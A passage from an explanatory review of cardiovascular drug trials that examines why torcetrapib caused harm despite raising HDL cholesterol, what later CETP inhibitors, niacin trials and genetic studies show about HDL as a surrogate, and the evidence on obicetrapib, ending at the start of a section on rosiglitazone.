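Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 72% and lowered LDL cholesterol by 25%. The hazard ratio for a major cardiovascular event (death from coronary heart disease, a non-fatal heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for unstable angina) was 1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.44. For death from any cause, it was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19). The trial therefore left little doubt that the drug did harm, but the size of its effect on deaths is uncertain. There was about one extra death for every 220 patients who took torcetrapib for a year and a half.

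### From the adrenal glands to blood pressure

Blood pressure rose by 4.5 mm Hg more on torcetrapib than on placebo, and blood tests suggested that the hormone aldosterone was the reason. Aldosterone, which the adrenal glands make, causes the kidneys to keep sodium and excrete potassium and acid. The extra sodium holds water in the circulation, which raises blood pressure, and the loss of acid raises bicarbonate in the blood. Patients on torcetrapib had more sodium and bicarbonate in their blood and less potassium, and later tests of stored samples also found more aldosterone.

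The shifts were small. *The Off-Target Effects of Torcetrapib* (Funder, 2009) reports that at 12 months, potassium was on average 0.14 mEq/L lower and sodium 0.61 mEq/L higher. Funder considers it not feasible to say exactly how much aldosterone rose, because the investigators measured it afterwards in leftover plasma.

Laboratory experiments showed that torcetrapib acts directly on adrenal cells. Funder describes work by Hu and colleagues, who treated human adrenal tumour cells with the drug. After one and two days, the cells had released as much aldosterone as cells treated with angiotensin II, a hormone that normally stimulates its production. Torcetrapib also switched on the genes for the enzymes that complete the last steps in making aldosterone and cortisol. Angiotensin II switched on the same genes, but its effect soon faded, whereas torcetrapib's lasted. Hu and colleagues also tested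 related compounds and found that a compound did not have to inhibit CETP to stimulate aldosterone.

Rats do not make CETP, so they provided a natural test of the same point. In *Dalcetrapib*, Stroes, Kastelein and colleagues (2009) gave rats either torcetrapib or dalcetrapib, another CETP inhibitor, for five days. In rats with inherited high blood pressure, a middle dose of torcetrapib raised blood pressure by 6.5 mm Hg, and the rise lasted as long as the treatment. In normal rats the rise was smaller and brief. Torcetrapib also increased the activity of genes in the hormone system that controls aldosterone, while dalcetrapib changed neither the activity of these genes nor blood pressure.

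Rats have no CETP, so torcetrapib must have raised their blood pressure by acting on something else, which makes this strictly an off-target effect. Rats therefore cannot show whether blocking CETP would also raise blood pressure, and the evidence on that comes from people. Armitage and colleagues describe two early trials of anacetrapib, a third CETP inhibitor, in 589 and 1,623 patients. Neither trial found any effect on blood pressure, although in the larger one anacetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by 138%, nearly twice as much as torcetrapib had. Genetic studies likewise found that common variants of the CETP gene that raise HDL cholesterol about as much as a small dose of torcetrapib have no detectable effect on blood pressure.

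Two later findings indicate that the problem may not be limited to torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein (CETP) as a drug target for cardiovascular disease* compared all the trials and found that anacetrapib and evacetrapib also raised blood pressure, though by less than torcetrapib. Rios, Neves and colleagues reported in *Cholesteryl ester-transfer protein inhibitors stimulate aldosterone biosynthesis in adipocytes through Nox-dependent processes* that CETP inhibitors stimulate aldosterone production in fat cells. Still, anacetrapib blocks CETP at least as well as torcetrapib, so if blocking CETP caused the rise in blood pressure, anacetrapib should have raised it at least as much.

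It is less clear which molecule torcetrapib acts on in the adrenal gland. Clerc, Stauffer and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms underlying off-target effects of the cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitor torcetrapib*, point to L-type calcium channels, which let calcium into cells. A computer simulation in *Drug Discovery Using Chemical Systems Biology* suggested instead that torcetrapib, anacetrapib and dalcetrapib bind differently to a group of hormone receptors that regulate blood pressure. This prediction is based on the shapes of the molecules and would need laboratory tests to confirm it.

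### Whether aldosterone explains the harm

It is now well established that torcetrapib raises aldosterone, but this does not prove that the extra aldosterone killed patients. The ILLUMINATE investigators wrote that they did not know how the drug caused harm. They had evidence of an off-target effect but could not rule out harm from blocking CETP.

Their main evidence that aldosterone was involved came from comparing patients within the torcetrapib group. Of those whose potassium fell by at least 0.1 mmol/L, 1.5% died, compared with 1.0% of the others. Similarly, 1.5% of patients with larger rises in bicarbonate died, compared with 0.9% of the rest. But deaths were more common among patients whose systolic pressure rose by 2.5 mm Hg or less (1.5%) than among those with larger rises (0.9%), the opposite of what one would expect if high blood pressure had caused the deaths.

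None of these comparisons is reliable, because they have the same weakness as the correlation between haematocrit and survival in the epoetin trial. For example, patients who became seriously ill may have stopped taking their tablets. They would then have had small rises in blood pressure and a high death rate, even if the rise in pressure was harmful. This could also explain why patients with larger rises in HDL cholesterol had fewer cardiovascular events, a result that some people found encouraging.

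The rise in blood pressure also looks too small to explain the excess deaths. When the trial stopped, the cardiologist Steven Nissen told Patient Care Online that there were more deaths than he would expect from a rise of 3 mm Hg over three years. The actual rise was 4.5 mm Hg. By a common rule of thumb from studies of middle-aged people, each extra 20 mm Hg of systolic pressure doubles the rate of death from heart disease. A rise of 4.5 mm Hg would then increase the rate by only about 17%, and probably by less in patients who had the higher pressure for under two years.

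*Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* (Williams, Murthy and colleagues, 2018) applied the Framingham score, which combines cholesterol, blood pressure and other standard risk factors, to several hundred ILLUMINATE patients. After three months, the estimated risk of a cardiovascular event had fallen from 6.1% to 4.6% in patients on torcetrapib and had hardly changed in those on atorvastatin alone. The score predicted this benefit even after accounting for the rise in blood pressure on torcetrapib. In the trial, the proportion of patients who had an event was 1.2 percentage points higher on torcetrapib than on atorvastatin alone.

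*High-Density Lipoprotein* extends the objection about size by arguing that an off-target effect would have to account for the observed harm and also cancel the benefit expected from the better cholesterol readings. The article puts that benefit at 25% for LDL and 75% for HDL, adds the 25% increase in the trial, and concludes that the hidden harm would have to be about 125%, which it calls highly unlikely. This calculation has two errors. The 25% increase was in cardiovascular events, not deaths, and hazard ratios should be multiplied rather than added. The table shows how large the hidden harm would have to be under different assumptions about the benefit.

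| Assumed benefit of the cholesterol changes | Hazard ratio from cholesterol alone | Hazard ratio of the hidden harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| LDL change prevents 10% of events | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| LDL change prevents 25% of events | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| LDL change prevents 25% and HDL change 75% of the rest | 0.19 | 6.67 |

With the article's own assumptions, the corrected figure is even less believable than 125%, but almost all of it comes from assuming that the rise in HDL cholesterol would prevent three-quarters of events. If raising HDL doesn't help at all, the hidden harm needed is much smaller. The second row is probably the most realistic. The benefit of lowering LDL cholesterol takes time to build up, so Armitage and colleagues estimated that a somewhat smaller fall in LDL on evacetrapib should have prevented about 9% of events over a similar period. A hidden harm of about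 1.4 isn't absurd, though the rise in blood pressure can't easily explain all of it.

Aldosterone could account for some of the difference, because it can damage arteries without raising blood pressure. Rader lists inflammation and poorer function of the endothelium, the inner lining of the arteries, among its effects. Torcetrapib may also harm the endothelium by other routes. In *Torcetrapib impairs endothelial function in hypertension*, Simic, Hermann and colleagues (2011) gave the drug for three weeks to rats with inherited high blood pressure. The rats' blood pressure rose for only three days, and their cholesterol and potassium did not change. But by the end, their arteries relaxed much less than they should have and contained more endothelin, a substance that narrows blood vessels. Bosentan, a drug that blocks endothelin, restored normal function.

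This would help to explain why patients with small rises in blood pressure were not spared. The experiment shows what torcetrapib can do to arteries, but the rats received more than a hundred times the patients' dose relative to body weight, so it doesn't show how large the effect was in the trial. Simic and colleagues also treated human artery-lining cells with torcetrapib. At concentrations that did not poison the cells, it made them produce less of an enzyme that helps arteries relax.

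A later analysis of ILLUMINATE doesn't fully fit any of these explanations. In *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012) found that the harm was confined to patients who took 10 mg of atorvastatin. In that group, the hazard ratio for death was 2.68 (confidence interval 1.58 to 4.54). Higher doses of the statin may have protected patients from torcetrapib's harmful effects. However, the investigators had chosen each patient's dose based on their LDL cholesterol, so patients on different doses differed in other ways, and subgroup results found after the fact often turn out to be due to chance.

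### Infections, cancer and altered HDL

The aldosterone explanation is weakest for noncardiovascular deaths. The torcetrapib group had 20 more of these than the placebo group, compared with 14 more cardiovascular deaths. Rader reports that cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 on placebo, and that infections killed nine on torcetrapib and none on placebo.

The difference in cancer deaths could easily be chance. If torcetrapib had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one trial in seven. The nine deaths from infection are harder to attribute to chance, because they would all fall in the same group in only about one trial in 256. But the investigators did not set out to test deaths from infection, and when people look through many causes of death, one of them is fairly likely to stand out.

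Rader suggests that blocking CETP might have contributed to these deaths by altering HDL. HDL carries proteins that take part in the immune response, and it can bind endotoxin, a bacterial toxin. Blocking CETP makes HDL particles larger and changes what they contain, which might weaken these defences. This would be an on-target side effect, so a CETP inhibitor without torcetrapib's off-target effects would share it.

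Altered HDL might also explain the cardiovascular harm. HDL helps return cholesterol to the liver for disposal, and much of that cholesterol normally reaches the liver after CETP has passed it to LDL and similar particles. Blocking CETP could close off this route, leaving patients with a lot of cholesterol in HDL without removing any more from the body. In one small study that Rader cites, torcetrapib did not increase the amount of cholesterol products in patients' stools. But in another, HDL from treated patients was somewhat better at drawing cholesterol out of macrophages, the immune cells that collect it in artery walls. On the day the news reported the trial's end, Nissen raised the possibility of "dysfunctional HDL" and warned that it would cast doubt on every drug that raised HDL by blocking CETP.

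Large outcome trials of dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib went against that warning. None produced anything like torcetrapib's increase in cardiovascular events. If blocking CETP were itself dangerous, these drugs should have been dangerous too, especially evacetrapib and anacetrapib, which block it more strongly. The main harm therefore very probably came from the torcetrapib molecule itself, as in Fleming's diagram D. This leaves open whether HDL is protective.

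Williams and colleagues looked for signs of other harmful effects by measuring 986 proteins in stored blood from 249 patients, taken before treatment and after three months of torcetrapib. Levels of 200 proteins had changed. Eight of the ten most affected pathways were involved in inflammation or immunity, which might be relevant to the deaths from infection. Eight of the changed proteins were linked to aldosterone. Renin, an enzyme that normally drives aldosterone production, had fallen, as expected if torcetrapib was stimulating the adrenal glands directly.

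They also applied a risk score based on nine proteins, which they had developed earlier on other patients. Compared with atorvastatin alone, torcetrapib raised the estimated risk by 1.08 percentage points, close to the 1.2-point increase in cardiovascular events found in the trial. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because about half of the patients in the sample went on to have an event or die, far more than in the trial as a whole, and the score rose by only 0.52 points among those who did not. Some of the researchers worked for SomaLogic, which makes the protein test and paid for the analysis. Still, the protein score correctly indicated harm where cholesterol and blood pressure together had indicated a benefit.

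A changed protein may cause harm or merely result from it. In *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two using Mendelian randomisation. This method works because people inherit gene variants more or less at random, so if those born with more of a protein also have higher blood pressure, the protein is probably a cause. They excluded the proteins that cholesterol and triglycerides affect, and had usable genetic data on 95 of the rest.

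Six of the 95 proteins appeared to influence blood pressure, and four of those had changed in the direction that would raise it, only slightly more than the three expected by chance. Torcetrapib lowered one of the four, PDE5A, and the genetic data suggest that this raises blood pressure. Yet sildenafil, which blocks the same protein, lowers blood pressure. Brody and colleagues think the effect may differ between tissues, and their data came only from blood. Most of the other changes seemed to result from the patients' altered physiology. Almost twenty years after the trial, researchers have good evidence that the molecule was to blame but cannot fully explain how it killed people.

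### What researchers could see before the trial ended

Doctors already knew from smaller trials that torcetrapib raised blood pressure, though by less than it did in ILLUMINATE. As the Framingham calculation shows, anyone who trusted the standard risk factors would have expected the better cholesterol readings to outweigh those increases.

Three trials that imaged patients' arteries might have provided a better warning. *Effect of torcetrapib on the progression of coronary atherosclerosis* (2007) reports one of them, ILLUSTRATE, in which investigators measured plaque in 1,188 patients with coronary disease by passing an ultrasound probe into their coronary arteries. They repeated the scan in 910 of these patients and found that torcetrapib had not slowed the disease. *Emerging therapeutic strategies to enhance HDL function* reports that plaques did shrink in the quarter of patients whose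 HDL cholesterol rose most, but this again compares patients by how they responded.

The two RADIANCE trials used ultrasound from outside the body to measure the wall thickness of the carotid arteries in the neck. RADIANCE 1 enrolled 900 patients with an inherited form of very high cholesterol. Over two years, torcetrapib raised their HDL cholesterol by 52% and lowered their LDL cholesterol by 21%, but the main measure of artery thickness was no better than on atorvastatin alone. The wall of one segment, the common carotid artery, thickened more on torcetrapib. RADIANCE 2, in 752 patients with high cholesterol and triglycerides, also found no benefit, and torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg compared with placebo.

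Artery images are also surrogates, but they measure something closer to a heart attack than cholesterol is, and here they were more accurate. They would have shown that torcetrapib was unlikely to help, but not that it would kill patients. The results came too late to matter because all three imaging trials ran alongside ILLUMINATE. When ILLUMINATE stopped, Nissen, who led ILLUSTRATE, had finished collecting data but did not yet know the results.

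If Pfizer had sought approval on cholesterol readings alone, the harm might have gone unnoticed for years, because doctors would have prescribed torcetrapib first to the patients at highest risk, whose heart attacks would not have seemed unusual. Medical Xpress reports that the FDA praised the company for running a large outcome trial so early. *Roles of peripheral lipoproteins and cholesteryl ester transfer protein* describes how developers of later CETP inhibitors have had to check for effects on blood pressure and aldosterone before going further. A drug with a different side effect could still pass those checks.

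## Whether raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease

Torcetrapib may have failed because the molecule was toxic, because HDL cholesterol does not protect arteries, or both. Other CETP inhibitors offered a way to test these explanations. If high HDL cholesterol prevents heart attacks, a drug that doubled it without torcetrapib's toxicity should prevent a great many heart attacks. If HDL cholesterol makes no difference, the same drug should do no harm but should help patients only by lowering LDL cholesterol.

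### Three more CETP inhibitors

Large placebo-controlled trials tested dalcetrapib, evacetrapib and anacetrapib in patients at high cardiovascular risk, most of whom also took statins. Armitage and colleagues compare the results, including levels of apolipoprotein B, a protein found on LDL and VLDL particles. Each particle carries one molecule of the protein, so its level shows how many of these particles are in the blood.

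| | dal-OUTCOMES (dalcetrapib) | ACCELERATE (evacetrapib) | REVEAL (anacetrapib) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 15,871 | 12,092 | 30,449 |
| Median follow-up | 31 months | 26 months | 49 months |
| HDL cholesterol | +27% | +132% | +104% |
| LDL cholesterol | No change | −37% | −17% |
| Apolipoprotein B | No change | −19% | −18% |
| Systolic blood pressure | +0.6 mm Hg | +1.2 mm Hg | +0.7 mm Hg |
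| Hazard ratio for the main outcome | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |

Dalcetrapib is the weakest of the three, but it best isolates the effect of raising HDL cholesterol because it did not change LDL cholesterol. *Effects of Dalcetrapib in Patients with a Recent Acute Coronary Syndrome* (Schwartz, Olsson and colleagues, 2012) reported that the drug raised HDL cholesterol without reducing cardiovascular events, which occurred in 8.3% of patients on dalcetrapib and 8.0% of those on placebo.

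Armitage and colleagues estimated how much benefit to expect from dalcetrapib. In population studies, people with 15 mg/dL more HDL cholesterol have 22% less coronary heart disease. If a few years of treatment could deliver half of that, as seems to happen when statins lower LDL cholesterol, dalcetrapib should have prevented about 11% of events. The trial's confidence interval rules out a benefit of more than 7%. But HDL cholesterol started at 42 mg/dL, so a 27% rise is only about 11 mg/dL, which reduces the expected benefit to 9%, closer to the 7% limit. The patients had also had a heart attack or unstable angina within the previous 12 weeks, and changes in cholesterol may do little to prevent events so soon afterwards. Armitage and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

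Evacetrapib provided a much stronger test. It raised HDL cholesterol by about 60 mg/dL, a difference associated with roughly 60% less coronary disease in population studies. Yet in its trial, 12.9% of patients on the drug had a cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. The trial should have detected even a quarter of the expected benefit.

None of the three drugs shared torcetrapib's harm. Consistent with this, *Safety and tolerability of dalcetrapib* (2009) reports that torcetrapib raised aldosterone production in human adrenal tumour cells but dalcetrapib did not. All three drugs raised blood pressure slightly, and the American College of Cardiology's *A Study of Dalcetrapib in Patients Hospitalized for an Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2013) suggests that the whole class of drugs may do so. By the rule of thumb used for torcetrapib, evacetrapib's 1.2 mm Hg rise would increase deaths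 from heart disease by only about 4%.

### Why anacetrapib helped a little

Anacetrapib was the only one of the four drugs to reduce cardiovascular events. In REVEAL, 10.8% of patients taking it died of coronary disease, had a heart attack or needed a procedure to reopen or bypass a coronary artery, compared with 11.8% on placebo. Anacetrapib doubled HDL cholesterol, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is the cholesterol carried by all other particles, by 17 mg/dL, so the benefit may not have come from raising HDL.

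The size of the benefit suggests that it came from the fall in non-HDL cholesterol rather than the rise in HDL. In trials of other treatments, each 40 mg/dL reduction in LDL cholesterol cuts heart attacks and strokes by about a quarter after the first year, and by perhaps half as much during the first year. If the same rule holds for non-HDL cholesterol, a reduction of 17 mg/dL over four years should prevent about 10% of events. The trial found 9%, with a confidence interval of 3% to 15%. HDL cholesterol rose by about 42 mg/dL, which should have prevented nearly 30% of events on its own, according to the estimate that Armitage and colleagues used for dalcetrapib. A small extra benefit from HDL is still possible, but the fall in non-HDL cholesterol would be enough to explain the result.

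LDL cholesterol also has a much better record as a surrogate. In an interview, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray* (Campbell, 2026), the cardiologist Kausik Ray counts five ways of lowering LDL cholesterol that have reduced cardiovascular events. No comparable list exists for raising HDL cholesterol.

If lowering LDL cholesterol helps, evacetrapib's 37% reduction should have helped too. One reason it didn't may be that the usual tests exaggerate how much CETP inhibitors lower LDL cholesterol. Laboratories often calculate LDL cholesterol by subtracting HDL cholesterol and an estimate of VLDL cholesterol from the total. They estimate VLDL cholesterol from triglycerides, assuming a fixed ratio of one to the other. CETP inhibitors raise the ratio of triglyceride to cholesterol in VLDL, so the formula subtracts too much and underestimates LDL cholesterol. Direct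 tests also overstate the reduction. In REVEAL, a direct test showed a 41% reduction in LDL cholesterol, but beta quantification, a slower method that first removes the VLDL, showed only 17%.

This does not fully explain ACCELERATE, because its investigators told Armitage and colleagues that they had used beta quantification. Armitage and colleagues still doubt the 37% figure, because apolipoprotein B fell by only 19%. They base their estimate of a 9% benefit on the smaller figure and call that estimate comfortably compatible with the trial. But a 9% benefit would be a hazard ratio of 0.91, which is at the very edge of the confidence interval.

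Trial length may matter more, because anacetrapib had little effect in the first two years and its benefit appeared only in the third and fourth. The investigators noted in their slides (University of Oxford, 2017) that the earlier CETP inhibitor trials had all stopped after about two years. ACCELERATE might have found a small benefit if it had continued.

Merck, which made anacetrapib, decided not to apply for approval. The benefit was modest, and the drug builds up in body fat. Researchers could still detect it in the blood of a few patients four years after the last dose.

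### Niacin

Large doses of niacin, a B vitamin, raise HDL cholesterol without involving CETP, so they provide a separate test of the surrogate. In AIM-HIGH, 3,414 patients with cardiovascular disease took a statin with either extended-release niacin or placebo. Median HDL cholesterol rose from 35 to 42 mg/dL in the niacin group, but 16.4% of that group had a cardiovascular event, compared with 16.2% of the placebo group. The investigators stopped the trial early, after three years. HDL cholesterol also rose somewhat in the placebo group, so the difference between the groups was small and the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

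HPS2-THRIVE was much larger, with 25,673 patients and a median follow-up of almost four years. Niacin raised HDL cholesterol by 6 mg/dL and lowered LDL cholesterol by 10 mg/dL compared with placebo. Major vascular events occurred in 13.2% of patients on niacin and 13.7% on placebo, a rate ratio of 0.96 with a confidence interval from 0.90 to 1.03. The fall in LDL cholesterol alone should have prevented about 6% of events, so again there is no remaining benefit to attribute to the rise in HDL cholesterol.

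Niacin also caused serious side effects in HPS2-THRIVE, including new diabetes, infections and bleeding. The patients took it with laropiprant, a drug that reduces flushing and may have had other effects. As with torcetrapib, side effects could have cancelled a benefit from raising HDL. But for this to explain the results for niacin, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib, each drug would need to have a hidden harm about equal to its hidden benefit.

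### People born with more HDL cholesterol

Any drug trial tests the drug's other effects along with its effect on the surrogate. Mendelian randomisation avoids this by studying gene variants, which people inherit by chance, instead of a treatment. A later illness cannot change which variant a person has. Researchers measure how much a variant raises HDL cholesterol, use population studies to calculate how much lower carriers' risk of heart disease would be if HDL cholesterol itself were protective, and compare this with the carriers' actual risk.

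Voight, Peloso and colleagues (2012), in *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, applied this to a variant in the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. According to *Dysfunctional High-Density Lipoprotein*, about 2.6% of people carry the variant, and it raises their HDL cholesterol by 0.29 standard deviations. In population studies, an increase of one standard deviation is associated with an odds ratio for heart attack of 0.62. Raising 0.62 to the power of 0.29 gives an expected odds ratio of 0.87 for carriers. The odds ratio is close to the relative risk when a disease is uncommon, so carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks.

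Carriers of the variant had about the same odds of a heart attack as non-carriers. Among 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the odds ratio for carriers was 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.11. Voight and colleagues also combined 14 common variants that affect only HDL cholesterol into a score. For each standard deviation increase in HDL cholesterol predicted by this score, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a wide interval from 0.68 to 1.26. A similar score for LDL cholesterol gave an odds ratio of 2.13, so the method could detect a causal effect.

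This became one of the best-known arguments against HDL cholesterol, but the result for the endothelial lipase variant has not held up. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* (Thomas, Wei and Tall, 2021) looked at the same variant in 122,733 people with coronary artery disease and 424,528 without, and found an odds ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.86 to 0.95). That is consistent with the 0.87 that the first study seemed to refute. It also lies inside the first study's interval, so the first study was too small to tell a 10% benefit from none.

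The variant also affects other blood fats. *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* found, using larger datasets than earlier studies, that it raises triglycerides, and Thomas and colleagues report that it raises LDL cholesterol a little. A variant, like a drug, can act through unmeasured pathways, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Here the extra effects should raise the risk of heart disease, so they cannot explain why carriers are protected, though they may have hidden part of the protection. Pleiotropy is common. Thomas and colleagues found that only 36% of the variants that affect HDL cholesterol have no detectable effect on other blood fats, body weight, diabetes or blood pressure.

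But they also found variants that raise HDL cholesterol and increase the risk. Each standard deviation of HDL cholesterol due to variants in *LCAT* or *LIPC*, the genes for two other enzymes that alter HDL, was associated with 28% higher odds of coronary disease. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* mentions that Voight and colleagues had linked another gene, *HNF4A*, to both higher HDL cholesterol and more heart attacks. If the amount of cholesterol in HDL protected people, it would not matter which gene had raised it. These contradictory results are better evidence against HDL cholesterol as a cause than the original null result.

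Genetic variants that affect CETP are more directly relevant to the drugs. Armitage and colleagues describe a study of 151,217 people in China, 24,373 of whom had a major vascular event. Variants that reduced CETP activity raised HDL cholesterol in this population but did not lower LDL cholesterol. The odds ratio for vascular events was 0.97 (0.91 to 1.04). The study is close to a natural version of the dalcetrapib trial, and its result is much the same. In European studies, where the variants also lower LDL cholesterol, carriers have fewer events, roughly in proportion to the reduction in apolipoprotein B.

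### What HDL does and how much of it there is

The remaining argument that HDL protects against heart disease is based on what the particles do, especially cholesterol efflux, in which they draw cholesterol out of macrophages in the artery wall. An HDL cholesterol reading measures how much cholesterol the particles hold at one moment, not how quickly they remove it from arteries. The reading can also be high because cholesterol is leaving the particles slowly.

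Thomas and colleagues think this could explain the contradictory genetic findings. When endothelial lipase is less active, HDL keeps more of its phospholipids, the fats that form the particle's surface, and may take up cholesterol better. The variants in *LCAT* and *LIPC* change how much cholesterol HDL holds without improving the removal of cholesterol from macrophages. If they are right, HDL cholesterol is a marker of efflux in some people but not others, and raising it helps only if efflux also improves.

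The efflux explanation is plausible, but it came after the results it explains, and trials have not yet supported it. CETP inhibitors increase efflux in laboratory tests, but patients gained little or nothing beyond what the fall in LDL cholesterol would predict. AEGIS-II tested the idea more directly by giving over 18,000 patients who had just had a heart attack four weekly infusions of either placebo or CSL112, a preparation of HDL's main protein that sharply increases efflux. By 90 days, 4.8% of those on CSL112 and 5.2% of those on placebo had died of cardiovascular causes or had another heart attack or a stroke, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ninety days may be too short, and efflux is only the first step in getting cholesterol out of the body. Still, as a candidate surrogate, efflux has the same problem that HDL cholesterol had in 2006, because it correlates with less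 disease but nobody has shown that raising it prevents disease.

### Obicetrapib

One company, NewAmsterdam Pharma, is still developing a CETP inhibitor, obicetrapib, but now presents it as a drug for lowering LDL cholesterol rather than raising HDL cholesterol. Nicholls, Nelson and colleagues state in their poster *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* that people with low CETP activity are protected by their lower LDL cholesterol, not their higher HDL cholesterol.

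The main evidence comes from BROADWAY, a trial in 2,530 patients with cardiovascular disease or an inherited form of high cholesterol. *Safety and Efficacy of Obicetrapib in Patients at High Cardiovascular Risk* (2025) reports that obicetrapib had lowered LDL cholesterol by 32.6 percentage points more than placebo after 84 days, the trial's main outcome. By day 365 the difference had shrunk to 24.0%, according to conference slides from NewAmsterdam Pharma (2025).

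*Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events in High-Risk Patients* (2025) pooled BROADWAY with BROOKLYN, a trial in 354 patients with inherited high cholesterol, to test for an effect on cardiovascular events. Over a year, 3.9% of patients on obicetrapib and 5.0% on placebo died of coronary disease, had a heart attack or an ischaemic stroke, or needed a coronary procedure. The hazard ratio was 0.77, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 1.11. These percentages correspond to about 120 patients with events, too few to show whether the drug works. Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* had already reached the same conclusion about BROADWAY alone, although NewAmsterdam's shares rose by more than 40% on that trial's figures.

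The pooled analysis becomes statistically significant only when the investigators divide it up. The hazard ratio was 1.03 in the first six months and 0.60 (0.37 to 0.99) in the second six. A drug that lowers LDL cholesterol would be expected to show a delayed benefit, but Nicholls and colleagues examined the timing in models they chose after the trials. Leaving out strokes also lowers the overall hazard ratio, to 0.68 (0.46 to 1.00). The percentages imply that this is because a stroke was the first event for about 0.7% of the obicetrapib group and 0.3% of the placebo group. Both the difference in strokes and the apparent benefit rest on very small numbers, so either may be due to chance.

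The apparent benefit, a 23% reduction in events in one year, is also suspiciously large and probably due in part to chance. Obicetrapib lowered non-HDL cholesterol by 32 mg/dL more than placebo. By the rule from earlier trials, that difference should prevent only about 11% of events in the first year and about 20% in later years.

NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) reports an analysis that attributes 84.5% of the reduction to lower levels of LDL cholesterol and lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle that obicetrapib also lowers. The figure is precise, but the effect it divides may not exist. Like other estimates of how much of an effect a surrogate explains, it is also open to the objection that patients were not randomly assigned to their cholesterol levels after treatment.

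Genetic studies strongly suggest that lipoprotein(a) causes heart disease. But in November 2026, investigators reported that pelacarsen, which lowers it, had not significantly reduced events among 8,323 patients in the Lp(a)HORIZON trial. Ray told Campbell that he still considers lipoprotein(a) a cause, and that lowering it might work only in some patients, earlier in the disease, or over a longer time. Mendelian randomisation compares people whose levels have differed since birth, so even when it correctly identifies a cause, a few years of treatment may be too late to help patients who already have diseased arteries.

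The PREVAIL trial, which has enrolled more than 9,500 patients with cardiovascular disease, could show whether obicetrapib prevents cardiovascular events. It had not reported results by early December 2026. NewAmsterdam Pharma planned to run an interim analysis in the last quarter of 2026 and report the result in the first quarter of 2027. If the trial does not stop then, the company expects to finish it by the end of 2027.

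Barchart's *NewAmsterdam Pharma sets PREVAIL interim analysis for Q4 2026* reports that executives told investors they were encouraged by a fall in the overall event rate in the second year. The executives do not know which patients are on the drug, so this rate combines both groups. It could have fallen because obicetrapib works or because all the patients are receiving better care. The company has also widened the main outcome to include all procedures to restore blood flow to the heart, not only urgent ones. This will add events and make an effect easier to detect, but doctors and patients have more discretion over a planned procedure than over a heart attack.

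The European Commission approved obicetrapib for high cholesterol in September 2026 without waiting for PREVAIL's final results, which it required the company to submit later, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026). This decision is more reasonable than approving torcetrapib for its effect on HDL cholesterol would have been, because LDL cholesterol has predicted benefit for several kinds of drug. But obicetrapib could still have a serious unmeasured harm. About 1,900 patients took it for a year in the pooled trials, which could easily have missed an increase in deaths like torcetrapib's.

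### Which diagram fits torcetrapib

The answer depends on the surrogate. Torcetrapib lowered LDL cholesterol, which is a cause of heart attacks, but the drug did more harm by another route than the lower LDL cholesterol did good (diagram D).

Diagram A also fits HDL cholesterol. The amount of cholesterol in HDL does not appear to be on the causal path to heart disease, so the 72% rise probably gave patients no benefit to offset the harm. Without its toxicity, torcetrapib would have performed roughly like anacetrapib, with a modest benefit from lowering LDL cholesterol. If anacetrapib had been the first of these drugs to reach a large trial, its doubling of HDL cholesterol and 9% reduction in events might well have persuaded people that raising HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease.

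## Rosiglitazone: one receptor, lower blood sugar and heart failure

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar and causes heart failure through the same receptor. A version that acted only on this receptor would therefore carry the same risk. Torcetrapib, by contrast, probably did most of its harm by acting on some molecule other than CETP.

The FDA approved rosiglitazone in 1999 because it lowered blood glucose and HbA1c. In *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (2007), Nissen and Wolski pointed out that cardiovascular disease causes more than 65% of deaths among people with diabetes, but that the early trials were too small to show how the drug affected it. Annual sales peaked at about $3.3 billion in 2006, according to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach,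 Wang and colleagues, 2020).

### How the drug lowers HbA1c

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood. Rosiglitazone is one of the thiazolidinediones, drugs that make tissues more sensitive to insulin. Chemists identified these drugs by that effect. Researchers didn't discover until 1995 that the drugs work by activating a receptor called PPAR-gamma, according to *Thiazolidinediones and Edema* (Horita, Nakamura and colleagues, 2015).

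PPAR-gamma is in the cell nucleus, where it attaches to DNA with a partner receptor and controls dozens of genes. It is most abundant in fat tissue, and cells that lack it cannot turn into fat cells. When rosiglitazone activates the receptor there, fat cells release less fatty acid into the blood, fewer inflammatory signals and more adiponectin, a hormone that improves the response to insulin. Muscle then takes up more glucose and the liver makes less, so HbA1c falls over the following months.

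It is not fully clear how these drugs improve insulin sensitivity. Mice with only one working copy of the PPAR-gamma gene are more sensitive to insulin than normal mice, which is odd if activating the receptor improves sensitivity. Horita and colleagues describe a proposal that the drugs work by stopping an enzyme from attaching phosphate to the receptor, not by switching on the receptor's usual genes. If so, chemists might be able to design drugs that keep the benefit and avoid some of the side effects.

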